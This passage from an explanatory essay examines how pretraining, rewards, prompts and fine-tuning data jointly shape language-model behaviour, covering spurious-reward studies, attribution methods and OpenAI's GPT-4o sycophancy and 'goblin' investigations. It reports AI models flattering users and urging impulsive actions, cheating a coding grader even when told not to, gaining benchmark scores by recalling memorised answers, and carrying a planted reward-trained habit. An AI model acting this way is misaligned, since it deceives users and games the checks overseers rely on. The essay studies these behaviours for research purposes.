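| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect, in which wording changes a decision, depends almost entirely on the base model. Loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, depends on the instruction data. Training on Tulu-2 instead of Flan strengthens the halo effect, in which one good trait influences the whole judgment, in OLMo but weakens it in T5. This is the clearest reversal among 32 biases, so some of its size may be due to chance.

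Summing the squared differences between these averages over all 32 biases gives a rough division of the variation among the four kinds of model. About 45 percent is associated with the base model, 30 percent with the instruction data and 25 percent with the interaction between them. Seed noise inflates the sums behind all three percentages. Subtracting its expected contribution raises the base model's share to about 55 percent and leaves a little over a quarter for the instruction data and a little under a fifth for the interaction. Pretraining is then the largest source, but nearly half of the variation involves the choice of instruction data, either alone or through the interaction.

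The experiment also used weaker fine-tuning than the original models received. To save computing, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used a method that approximates full fine-tuning. Their models recovered at least 85 percent of the original gain on MMLU, but their biases were much weaker. The released Flan-T5 scores 0.90 on favoring one's own group and 0.50 on judging arguments by whether their conclusions are believable, while the experiment's versions averaged 0.19 and 0.10. An experiment that weakens one of its inputs will tend to understate that input's effect.

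The Llama 2 and Mistral models avoid this weakness because other teams had fine-tuned them in full. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible split would arise by chance one time in ten.

The experiment compared only two base models and two instruction datasets. "Pretraining" here means the difference between OLMo and T5, which differ in design and size as well as in their corpora. "Instruction data" means the difference between Tulu-2 and Flan, two general-purpose datasets that were not written to create or remove a bias. A third dataset full of anchored estimates might have made instruction data the larger source of anchoring, and a third base model similar to OLMo might have reduced the share of pretraining. The experiment supports only the conclusion that replacing OLMo with T5 changes the overall pattern of biases more than replacing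 Tulu-2 with Flan does.

### Rewards that help one base model and not another

Some of the strongest evidence that training inputs interact comes from rewards that carry no information. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program, instead of a reward model, scores each response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program with a coin toss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specializes in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Its accuracy was initially 49.4 percent. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution by 24.1.

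The same random and incorrect rewards did little for models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and sometimes made them worse. Someone who tested only Qwen might have concluded that the reward hardly matters, and someone who tested only Llama that it has to be correct. Here too, the measured effect of correct rewards depends heavily on the choice of contrast. Qwen scored 29.1 points higher with correct rewards than with no reinforcement learning, but only 7.7 points higher than with random rewards.

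Shao and colleagues looked for something in Qwen's pretraining that random rewards could amplify. Before training with these rewards, 65 percent of Qwen's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run code. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, well above the rate for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90 percent. To test the effect of this habit directly, the researchers made several models begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. No change of scale can remove this difference, because the effect is positive in one model and negative in the other.

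The researchers attribute the amplification under random rewards to *clipping*, the algorithm's limit on how far each update can change the probability of a response. They calculated that, although random rewards favor no response over any other, clipping biases the updates toward responses the model was already likely to give. In runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time and answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On problems from a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems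 that could not have been in any corpus, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. They concluded that random rewards help Qwen recall answers from pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes a similar view and tries to locate the network layers where reasoning changes to recall.

The evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500 is very strong. It is less certain that memorization explains the whole gain, because the fresh problems are also a different kind of problem. They are long numerical expressions to evaluate, and a habit that helps with word problems may not help with those. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination because none of its own training datasets appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but copies could still have been present elsewhere on the web. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves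 wrote that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

The two sides agree more about apportioning responsibility than they appear to. Both hold that reinforcement learning brought out something Qwen had acquired in pretraining, so both attribute the gain to an interaction between the two stages. They disagree about whether pretraining supplied a way of reasoning or a store of answers. If it supplied answers, "accuracy on MATH-500" was a poor name for the behavior whose causes they were investigating.

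Base models also differ in how well they cope with rewards that are only partly wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checking. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed for 30 percent.

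### Varying the base model, the reward and the prompts

Comparing Qwen with Llama changes everything about the base model at once. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) made a more specific change, using one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one hard competition problem. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of the model toward the correct answer and another away from it, and left a third unchanged. They then trained each copy separately with two rewards, one that gave credit only for the correct final answer and one that gave partial credit for useful steps. The table shows how often each version solved the problem.

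| Reward | Fine-tuned toward the answer (percent) | Unchanged (percent) | Fine-tuned away from it (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Final answer only | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Partial credit for steps | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0 |

Training with a reward for only the final answer adds 6 points to the success rate of the unchanged model and 59 to that of the model fine-tuned toward the answer, an interaction of 53 points. The interaction looks much smaller on a multiplicative scale, where the separate effects would predict 69 percent for the combination, but it is still present. With partial credit, the interaction changes sign. The unchanged model reaches a high success rate with that reward alone, and the earlier fine-tuning adds nothing. Whether the fine-tuning was necessary for a high success rate therefore depends on which reward followed it. These figures come from a single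 problem and 128 attempts per model, so the gap between 86.7 and 92.2 percent could easily be chance.

The results qualify the earlier point that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a response that never appears. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen3-8B never produced it before training, and an all-or-nothing reward left the rate at zero. Qwen3-1.7B produced it about 0.5 percent of the time, and the same reward raised this to 10 percent. A reward for coming close to the wording raised it to nearly 50 percent. Rewarding partial success can thus build a response in stages, if the early stages appear.

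Their remaining experiment varied the prompts used in reinforcement learning, with random rewards throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when trained on a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts, as in *Spurious Rewards*. When trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary conversations, it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. The narrow set cut OLMo 3's accuracy on school-level word problems from 86 percent to about 32 percent and left its other abilities nearly intact, while a broad set damaged all of them. The damage spread further with broader prompts, but whether the narrow training helped or hurt depended on the base model.

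This design includes three of the inputs in the invented case: a starting model, a reward and a set of prompts. But Clay and colleagues varied the reward without changing the prompts, then varied the prompts using only random rewards. Because they did not cross all three inputs, their results cannot give a three-way interaction term. The narrow and broad prompt sets differ in size as well as subject matter. The researchers also did not vary written principles or filters.

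### The same responses for two checkpoints

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a better base model also generates better responses to learn from. *Exploration vs Exploitation* uses this to explain why random rewards help stronger models, which produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the base model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two *checkpoints*, or saved stages, of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from after a further 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of more selective text.

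Each checkpoint generated a set of responses to arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned rewards to them at random. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times for each combination. On the first checkpoint's responses, the first checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the second gained 4.5. On the second checkpoint's responses, the first gained 2.9 points and the second gained 13.7. Both checkpoints received the same responses and rewards within each set, so something other than the quality of the responses must explain the gaps between the checkpoints.

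The averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the checkpoints started from different levels. When trained on the second checkpoint's responses, the first checkpoint went from 2.5 to 5.4 percent and the second from 13.5 to 27.2 percent. The second gained almost five times as many percentage points, but both rates roughly doubled. The best runs are stronger evidence, because the second checkpoint reached 80 percent in one run, while the first never ended above 14 percent.

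In ordinary reinforcement learning with the same family of checkpoints, the effect of a reward depended heavily on the amount of pretraining. After 34 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5. After 3,896 billion, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly into the next stage, random rewards gave an average gain of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs did extremely well. Across twelve checkpoints from that stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Testing a single checkpoint could therefore have suggested that random rewards hurt accuracy, barely changed it, or improved it substantially.

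Mao and colleagues also varied the training prompts. They replaced the problems with strings of random tokens and gave random rewards. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, and in the other they removed it. The model started at 20.5 percent accuracy on a separate test of real problems. After training with the instruction, it reached 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent in every run. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction contained no mathematics, and the rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so any explanation of the large gains also has to include what the model had learned in pretraining.

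## Estimating effects from a single training run

A factorial experiment on three inputs takes eight training runs, but a company that has built a full-sized assistant has usually done only one. Several methods use the records of that run to estimate what would have happened without part of the training. They calculate how a very small change in training would alter the final model, then assume that a large change would have a proportionally larger effect. This assumption often holds over short stretches of training, but it is much less reliable for pretraining and for inputs that depend on each other.

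### Skipping a stage without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model would have behaved if one stage of its training had not happened. A stage can be any set of updates, such as all of fine-tuning. They measure behavior with a function γ of the final weights θ, usually the log-likelihood of a particular answer (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it). The effect of stage S is then:

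τ(S) = γ(θ_final) − γ(θ_final without S)

The actual run supplies the first term. The second would require another run, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the difference one update at a time. Suppose that update t had not happened. Immediately afterwards, the weights would have differed from the actual ones by exactly that update:

d = θ_after − θ_before

Every later update changes this difference, because the gradient depends on the current weights. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of second derivatives that gives the approximate change in the gradient when the weights shift. If η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, one more update turns the difference into:

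d_next = d − η(H + λI)d

Here I is the identity matrix. This version leaves out momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next and which the full method also tracks. Repeating the step for all later updates gives the difference at the end of training. The last calculation is a dot product, which multiplies each weight's difference by the behavior's sensitivity to that weight and adds up the results:

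estimated effect of update t = ∇γ(θ_final) · d_final

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and one update raises it by 0.10. If each of the two remaining updates removes a fifth of the difference, 0.064 remains at the end of training. If the log-likelihood of a flattering answer rises by 5 for each unit increase in the weight, the update's estimated effect is 5 × 0.064 = 0.32, which makes the answer about 38 percent more probable.

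The *accountability attribution score* of a stage is the sum of these estimates over all its updates. The differences in weights do not depend on the behavior, so a company can calculate them once and reuse them later for behaviors it had not thought to test.

In the invented case, the company could estimate what reinforcement learning added as a whole, but this would not show the effect of replacing R with the accuracy-only reward model. P and S would share one score because they shape the same fine-tuning examples. The calculation also misses one of the main ways these inputs interact. It keeps all later training examples as they were, but a model that had skipped fine-tuning would have generated different responses for R to score.

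### Tests against retraining

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores by retraining models with a stage skipped and comparing the actual effects with the estimates across test examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a small network with 128 units per hidden layer. The skipped parts included a single inserted digit, a few mislabeled batches and whole stages of rotated images. The average correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.9456. An earlier method that they adapted to stages reached 0.9417, so including more detail about the optimizer made little difference there.

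They then trained larger models in three stages, each with different data. The correlations varied more:

| Data | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet-18 | 0.5524 | 0.6953 | 0.8436 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Gemma 3, size not given | 0.8576 | 0.9789 | 0.9746 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | DenseNet-121 | 0.9326 | 0.9809 | 0.7414 |

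A high correlation shows that the method identifies which test examples a stage affected most. Dividing up responsibility depends as much on the size of the effects as on their order, and the estimates could still be the wrong size, since doubling all of them would leave the correlation unchanged.

Another experiment tested whether the scores could be used to choose which training stages to skip. Zhang and colleagues divided training on CelebA into ten stages and looked for those in which a hair-color classifier learned to rely on gender. As predicted, skipping the two stages with the highest scores lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.1130, and skipping the one with the lowest score raised it by 0.0856.

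The largest language model whose size the paper reports has 410 million parameters, and only 788,000 adapter parameters were trained in it. For models of this family with 70 to 410 million parameters, estimates for a stage of 20 updates correlated with retraining results at 0.87 to 0.99. The full calculation uses matrices with twice as many rows as the model has parameters, so for bigger models the paper suggests treating layers separately, which ignores effects between layers. It leaves open whether the method can work for large models.

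### Why pretraining is hardest to judge

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of a stage's score:

|error| ≤ ½ · L · D² · e^(2ηΛn)

D is the combined size of the stage's updates, and n is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. Λ measures how fast two slightly different runs can drift apart, η is now the largest learning rate, and L depends on the curvature of the loss and the behavior. The exponential matters most. If ηΛ is 0.001, it equals about 7 for a stage that begins 1,000 updates before the end of training, and nearly 500 million for one that begins 10,000 updates before.

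Pretraining begins with the first update and usually includes most of the rest, so both n and D are large. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual error could be small, but a limit in the hundreds of millions doesn't show that it is. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the learning rate and the length of training as the two factors that control the error of the first-order approximation itself.

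An experiment on small language models suggests that the problem occurs in practice. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then used MAGIC to calculate the exact first-order effect of each block of training text. As they worked backward through the 30,518 updates, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per update. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor with more than 50 digits, and 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. When the researchers capped the derivative's growth, every score was finite, but the rank correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds, which is close to chance.

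Estimates were much better over shorter stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues estimated effects over four windows of 100 updates and checked each against 48 retraining runs. The median correlation was at least 0.86 in every window and at least 0.99 in three. Patterns for whole kinds of text carried over to another seed, batch size or optimizer, but rankings of individual blocks did not, with correlations of at most 0.09.

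A company could therefore use such a method to estimate which texts mattered in a short stretch late in pretraining, and check the estimate by retraining from a saved checkpoint. Estimating the effect of all of pretraining is harder, and even an accurate estimate would rely on a comparison with "no pretraining", which has the problems described earlier.

### When separate effects do not add up

Adding up separate effects can give the wrong total even if each effect is exactly right. In the invented case, removing only P from the full pipeline lowers the rate of praise by 38 points, and removing only S lowers it by 36, for a sum of 74. Removing both leaves only R and lowers the rate from 50 percent to 8 percent, a drop of 42 points.

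The sum counts 32 points twice because they disappear if either P or S is missing. Of these, 2 come from the interaction between P and S, and 30 come from the interaction among all three inputs. A logarithmic scale reduces the problem but does not remove it. The separate changes in the logarithm of the rate are 1.43 and 1.27, which add up to 2.70, while the joint change is 1.83.

The accountability score has the same weakness, because it estimates each update's effect with all the others in place and then adds up the estimates. If two updates in a stage are useful only together, both get credit for the same change.

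*Influence functions*, an earlier method from statistics, use only the final model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. The estimated change in a quantity f is ∇f · H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the total training loss. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) summed these estimates over groups of 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples. They built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets and retrained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, without each group. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions could be far off in size.

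Most of the predictions were too small, while the sum for P and S is too large. The direction of the error depends on how the members of a group interact. Removing one of several similar examples may change little because the model learns the same thing from the others, so the separate effects add up to less than the effect of removing them all. P and S are closer to the opposite case, where each is useful mainly when the other is present. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples showing that the high correlations do not always hold, and their models were far simpler than language models.

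The arithmetic experiment gives a more extreme case. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of text at random. Yet adding up the scores would suggest that worked examples hardly mattered. Blocks of them were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in a window, and their average score was close to zero. Adding up scores and deleting text measure very different things, although the comparison here is not exact, because the deletion runs lasted longer than the windows and worked examples were the only texts in the format of the test.

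### Adding pairwise interactions

One remedy is to estimate interactions as well. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. On six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks, the resulting estimates tracked the results of retraining without a group substantially better than the simple sum of individual influences did.

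Pairwise terms would fix the calculation for P and S, since subtracting the 32 points counted twice from their sum of 74 gives the correct 42, but they would not be enough for all three inputs. The separate removal effects are 38, 36 and 43, which total 117. The overlaps are 32 points for P and S, 34 for P and R, and 33 for S and R. Subtracting these overlaps leaves 18 points, but removing all three inputs lowers the rate by 48. The missing 30 points are the three-way interaction, so a method that measured every pair perfectly would still miss most of the effect.

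Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, take a different approach. Instead of asking what would have happened without an example, they divide the change in loss at each update among the examples in that batch. They use the Shapley value, an example's average added effect over all orders of introducing the examples. In the first-order version, example z gets this part of the change in loss on a test text:

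−η ∇ℓ(test text) · ∇ℓ(z)

In the first-order version, a training example gets credit for lowering the loss on a test text when their gradients point in similar directions. The second-order version adds interactions between pairs of examples in the same batch. In tests on GPT-2, the estimated change in loss from a single update was generally off by less than 10 percent with the first-order version and less than 4 percent with the second-order version.

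Those small errors do not show that the method predicts the results of retraining equally well. Wang and colleagues start each calculation from the weights that the actual run had reached, so they leave out how removing an example would have changed later updates. In effect, they take the running total of loss reductions described earlier and split each entry among the examples in its batch, so reinforcement learning still gets credit for gains that P and S made possible. The second-order terms do not correct this, because the fine-tuning examples and the responses that R scores are never in the same batch.

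The method also needs the test texts before training begins, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. A company that noticed the flattery only after training would have to repeat the run or reconstruct it from saved checkpoints.

### Checking attributions for post-training behaviors

Several studies from 2026 trace an unwanted behavior to particular training examples and then test the result by retraining. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. After preference training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On a set of such prompts, 7.63 percent of its responses were harmful.

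The researchers ranked the 378,341 preference pairs in three main ways. One compared gradients. Another used a language model as a judge and ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The last compared activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. They calculated how activations differed between harmful and harmless answers, then looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. For each ranking, they removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. The table gives the rate of harmful responses after this retraining.

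| Pairs removed | By gradient (percent) | By judged toxicity (percent) | By activation (percent) | At random (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 | 6.78 |
| 12,000 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 | 8.18 |
| 30,000 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 | 6.67 |

With the gradient ranking, the rate of the behavior rose from 3.10 percent after removing 12,000 pairs to 5.78 percent after removing 30,000. If effects were additive and all the removed pairs had contributed to the behavior, removing more of them would have lowered the rate further. Some of the rise may be chance, since the rates after random removal also differ by 1.5 points. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes less reliable for examples less like the behavior.

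They also removed data by source. Twenty language models had written the responses, and some had written an unusually large share of the highest-ranked chosen responses. Removing all the data from the four most overrepresented models cut the rate to between 1.17 and 3.28 percent, depending on the ranking method.

Many of the top-ranked pairs were obviously faulty, in that the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Ranking by activation did much worse on the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied in Olmo 3. They removed 60,000 pairs without reducing it, and concluded that the cause was spread through the data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reproduced the failure, although removing 30,000 pairs using its own version of the ranking produced a small, statistically significant reduction. Ranking examples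 seems to work when a limited number of them each push clearly toward the behavior, and to work poorly when the behavior comes from a slight tendency in a large share of the data.

Estimating effects is harder still in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B by giving extra reward to some responses that contained a nonsense word. The standard gradient methods found the rewarded responses at four to five times the rate expected by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behavior, did nearly as well, and on two of three seeds it beat every targeted method. The targeted methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning something. Attempts to identify individual responses gave different results across seeds.

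The planted cause was real, at least in a closely matched earlier setup. When Nautiyal retrained the model in that setup without the rewarded responses, the share of test prompts that produced the nonsense word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses at random did not change the share on any seed.

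## Tracing a behavior in a released model: two OpenAI investigations

Nautiyal could check an attribution by retraining a small model without the suspect responses. OpenAI has published two investigations of unwanted behavior in models already in public use, and neither reports such a check. The investigators worked from user complaints, internal tests, training records and comparisons between model versions.

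### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before each conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

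OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, attributed the behavior to one cause, too much attention to short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, attributed it to a combination of changes in one update, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

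The invented case shows why testing each input separately cannot reveal this kind of problem. If the company rejects any model that praises plans more than 10 percent of the time, it will approve P, S and R when it tests each alone, even though the combined model praises them 50 percent of the time. Testing each input more carefully would not help, because most of the rise occurs only when inputs are combined.

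A weakened reward signal could produce the same pattern. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.25 points toward flattery. The honest answer still leads by 1.75 points after one change and by 0.5 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.75, so reinforcement learning starts to favor it. The shifts in the scores add together, but the direction of training reverses only when the engineers make the third change, whichever one that is.

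A simpler explanation is that the tests may have missed the problem because they didn't measure it. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. If nobody measured sycophancy when testing the changes separately, then "beneficial" meant beneficial by other measures, and the new feedback reward could have passed even if it caused most of the sycophancy by itself. In that case OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy more than it needed to test combinations, but the published evidence does not show which it needed more.

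OpenAI observed that the whole update was more sycophantic than the version it replaced, although it published no rates for either. It inferred that the changes had caused this jointly, and presented that as an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It was especially cautious about memory, which it had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases, without evidence of a broad effect. A factorial experiment on feedback, memory and fresher data would require training eight models, and OpenAI did not report training any with only some of the changes. Restoring the old version ended the harm, but because it removed every change at once, it also gave up whatever benefits they had and could not show which of them mattered.

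### Creature metaphors: where the habit was concentrated

The other investigation, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), examines a mostly harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Such a comparison shows when the change happened, but it cannot identify the cause because a new model differs from its predecessor in many ways.

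After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, the investigators found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions. Its responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions each as the rest:

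(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, which is a good reason to look first at the Nerdy personality. But Nerdy responses differed from the others in several ways at once. They followed a playful prompt, which OpenAI thought partly explained the habit. The users had chosen a playful assistant and may have asked more about fantasy games. The model had also received special training for this personality.

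The 66.7 percent is therefore not the share of mentions that Nerdy's training caused. That share could be lower, because the prompt might have produced some mentions without the training, or higher, because the training might have caused mentions in other conversations too. Some press reports overlooked the difference. Mint's *Explained* says Nerdy "was responsible for" 66.7 percent of the mentions, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* says it "drove" them.

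### What the reward audit measured

The investigators next used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses that the model had generated during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined.

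Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It does not isolate the effect of the word itself, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The investigators could have replaced each goblin with a duller image, kept the rest of the response the same and scored it again, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

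The 76.2 percent is also a count of datasets, so it gives no idea of how strongly the reward favored creatures. Suppose a share p of responses contains the word, and training gives those responses w times the weight of the others. The share after one round is then:

pw / (pw + 1 − p)

Weights of 1.5 and 1.05 would both count as favoring creatures, but if the word initially appears in 2 percent of responses, the first raises that share to about 3 percent and the second to only 2.1 percent.

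This calculation is a simple case of the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that separates the effect of selection on a trait from other changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. One of its experiments tracked three features of a model's internal activity during training on school mathematics problems. At first, one feature correlated with higher rewards, one with lower rewards and one with neither. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and course of the change could differ. Likewise, OpenAI's audit is better evidence that the reward increased mentions than of how much it increased them.

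Researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, have since proposed trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring such pressures. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they write that qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of why traits become more common in training. Their measurements are meant to give investigators a shared basis for comparing and testing those arguments.

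### How the goblins could have spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain why the model mentioned goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, both with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behavior.

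Two rates can rise by the same proportion but by very different amounts. If the rates had been 7.8 percent with the prompt and 0.1 percent without it, and both had doubled, the first would have risen by 7.8 percentage points and the second by 0.1. A common cause, such as another reward that favored whimsical language under every prompt, could also have produced the parallel rise. Training a model without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished between these possibilities, but OpenAI reported no such run.

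Experiments on small models suggest that transfer is possible but depends on other training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that all mentioned goblins and varied the accompanying system prompt. One of the prompts was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained with that line as the only system prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 points higher under it than the average under other prompts, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt.

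In another experiment, they trained some models first on goblin answers with no system prompt, and then on goblin answers under a specific prompt. The table gives averages over three specific prompts.

| Goblin training | Rate under the specific prompt (percent) | Average rate under other prompts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
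| Both, in that order | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Training under a specific prompt had almost no effect under other prompts by itself, but after the earlier training it raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. If an untrained model almost never mentions goblins, about 21 of those 68 percentage points come from the interaction between the two stages. Rewards given only under the Nerdy prompt might similarly have spread because other training had already made goblins part of the model's ordinary style.

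These models learned by imitating examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from rewards. Zhao and colleagues separately used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a grader it could cheat. The model cheated on 49.8 percent of problems under the prompt used in training and on 53.6 percent under a prompt that forbade cheating. A rewarded habit can therefore spread widely to other prompts, at least when it is trained under an ordinary prompt for a programmer. They also found that behavior usually spread less when the training prompt took the model further from its default persona, which may apply to Nerdy.

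OpenAI proposed that reusing the model's responses as training data had strengthened the habit. In this account, the reward favored playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its responses then became fine-tuning examples, which made goblins more common still. The evidence for the last step is the many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that OpenAI found in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not publish how many there were, how many came from earlier models' responses, or how a model trained without them would behave.

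### What "root cause" means

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Given the earlier figures, mentions would fall by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then saw them as rarely as everyone else did. But retiring a personality changes the instructions that precede a conversation, not the model's weights, so the fall is weak evidence about training.

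OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. It gave no separate result for either measure, so a reader cannot tell whether either one alone would have been enough. It also published no goblin rate for a model trained after both changes.

GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators identified the reward. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, but mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4, so the personality prompt was not necessary for the habit in GPT-5.5. The reward might still have been necessary, since OpenAI did not say whether GPT-5.5's training had included it. The goblins in the fine-tuning data could also have produced the rise, with or without the reward. OpenAI dealt with the immediate problem by instructing the model in Codex not to mention creatures, which did not require knowing the cause.

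OpenAI called its finding the "root cause". This could mean the event that started the habit, a condition without which it would not have occurred, or something whose removal would end it. The Nerdy reward could have started the habit, but removing it may not end the habit if later models learn to mention goblins from text that earlier models wrote. Pretraining and the playful prompt probably contributed too, because the reward could reinforce mentions of goblins only after the model had produced some.

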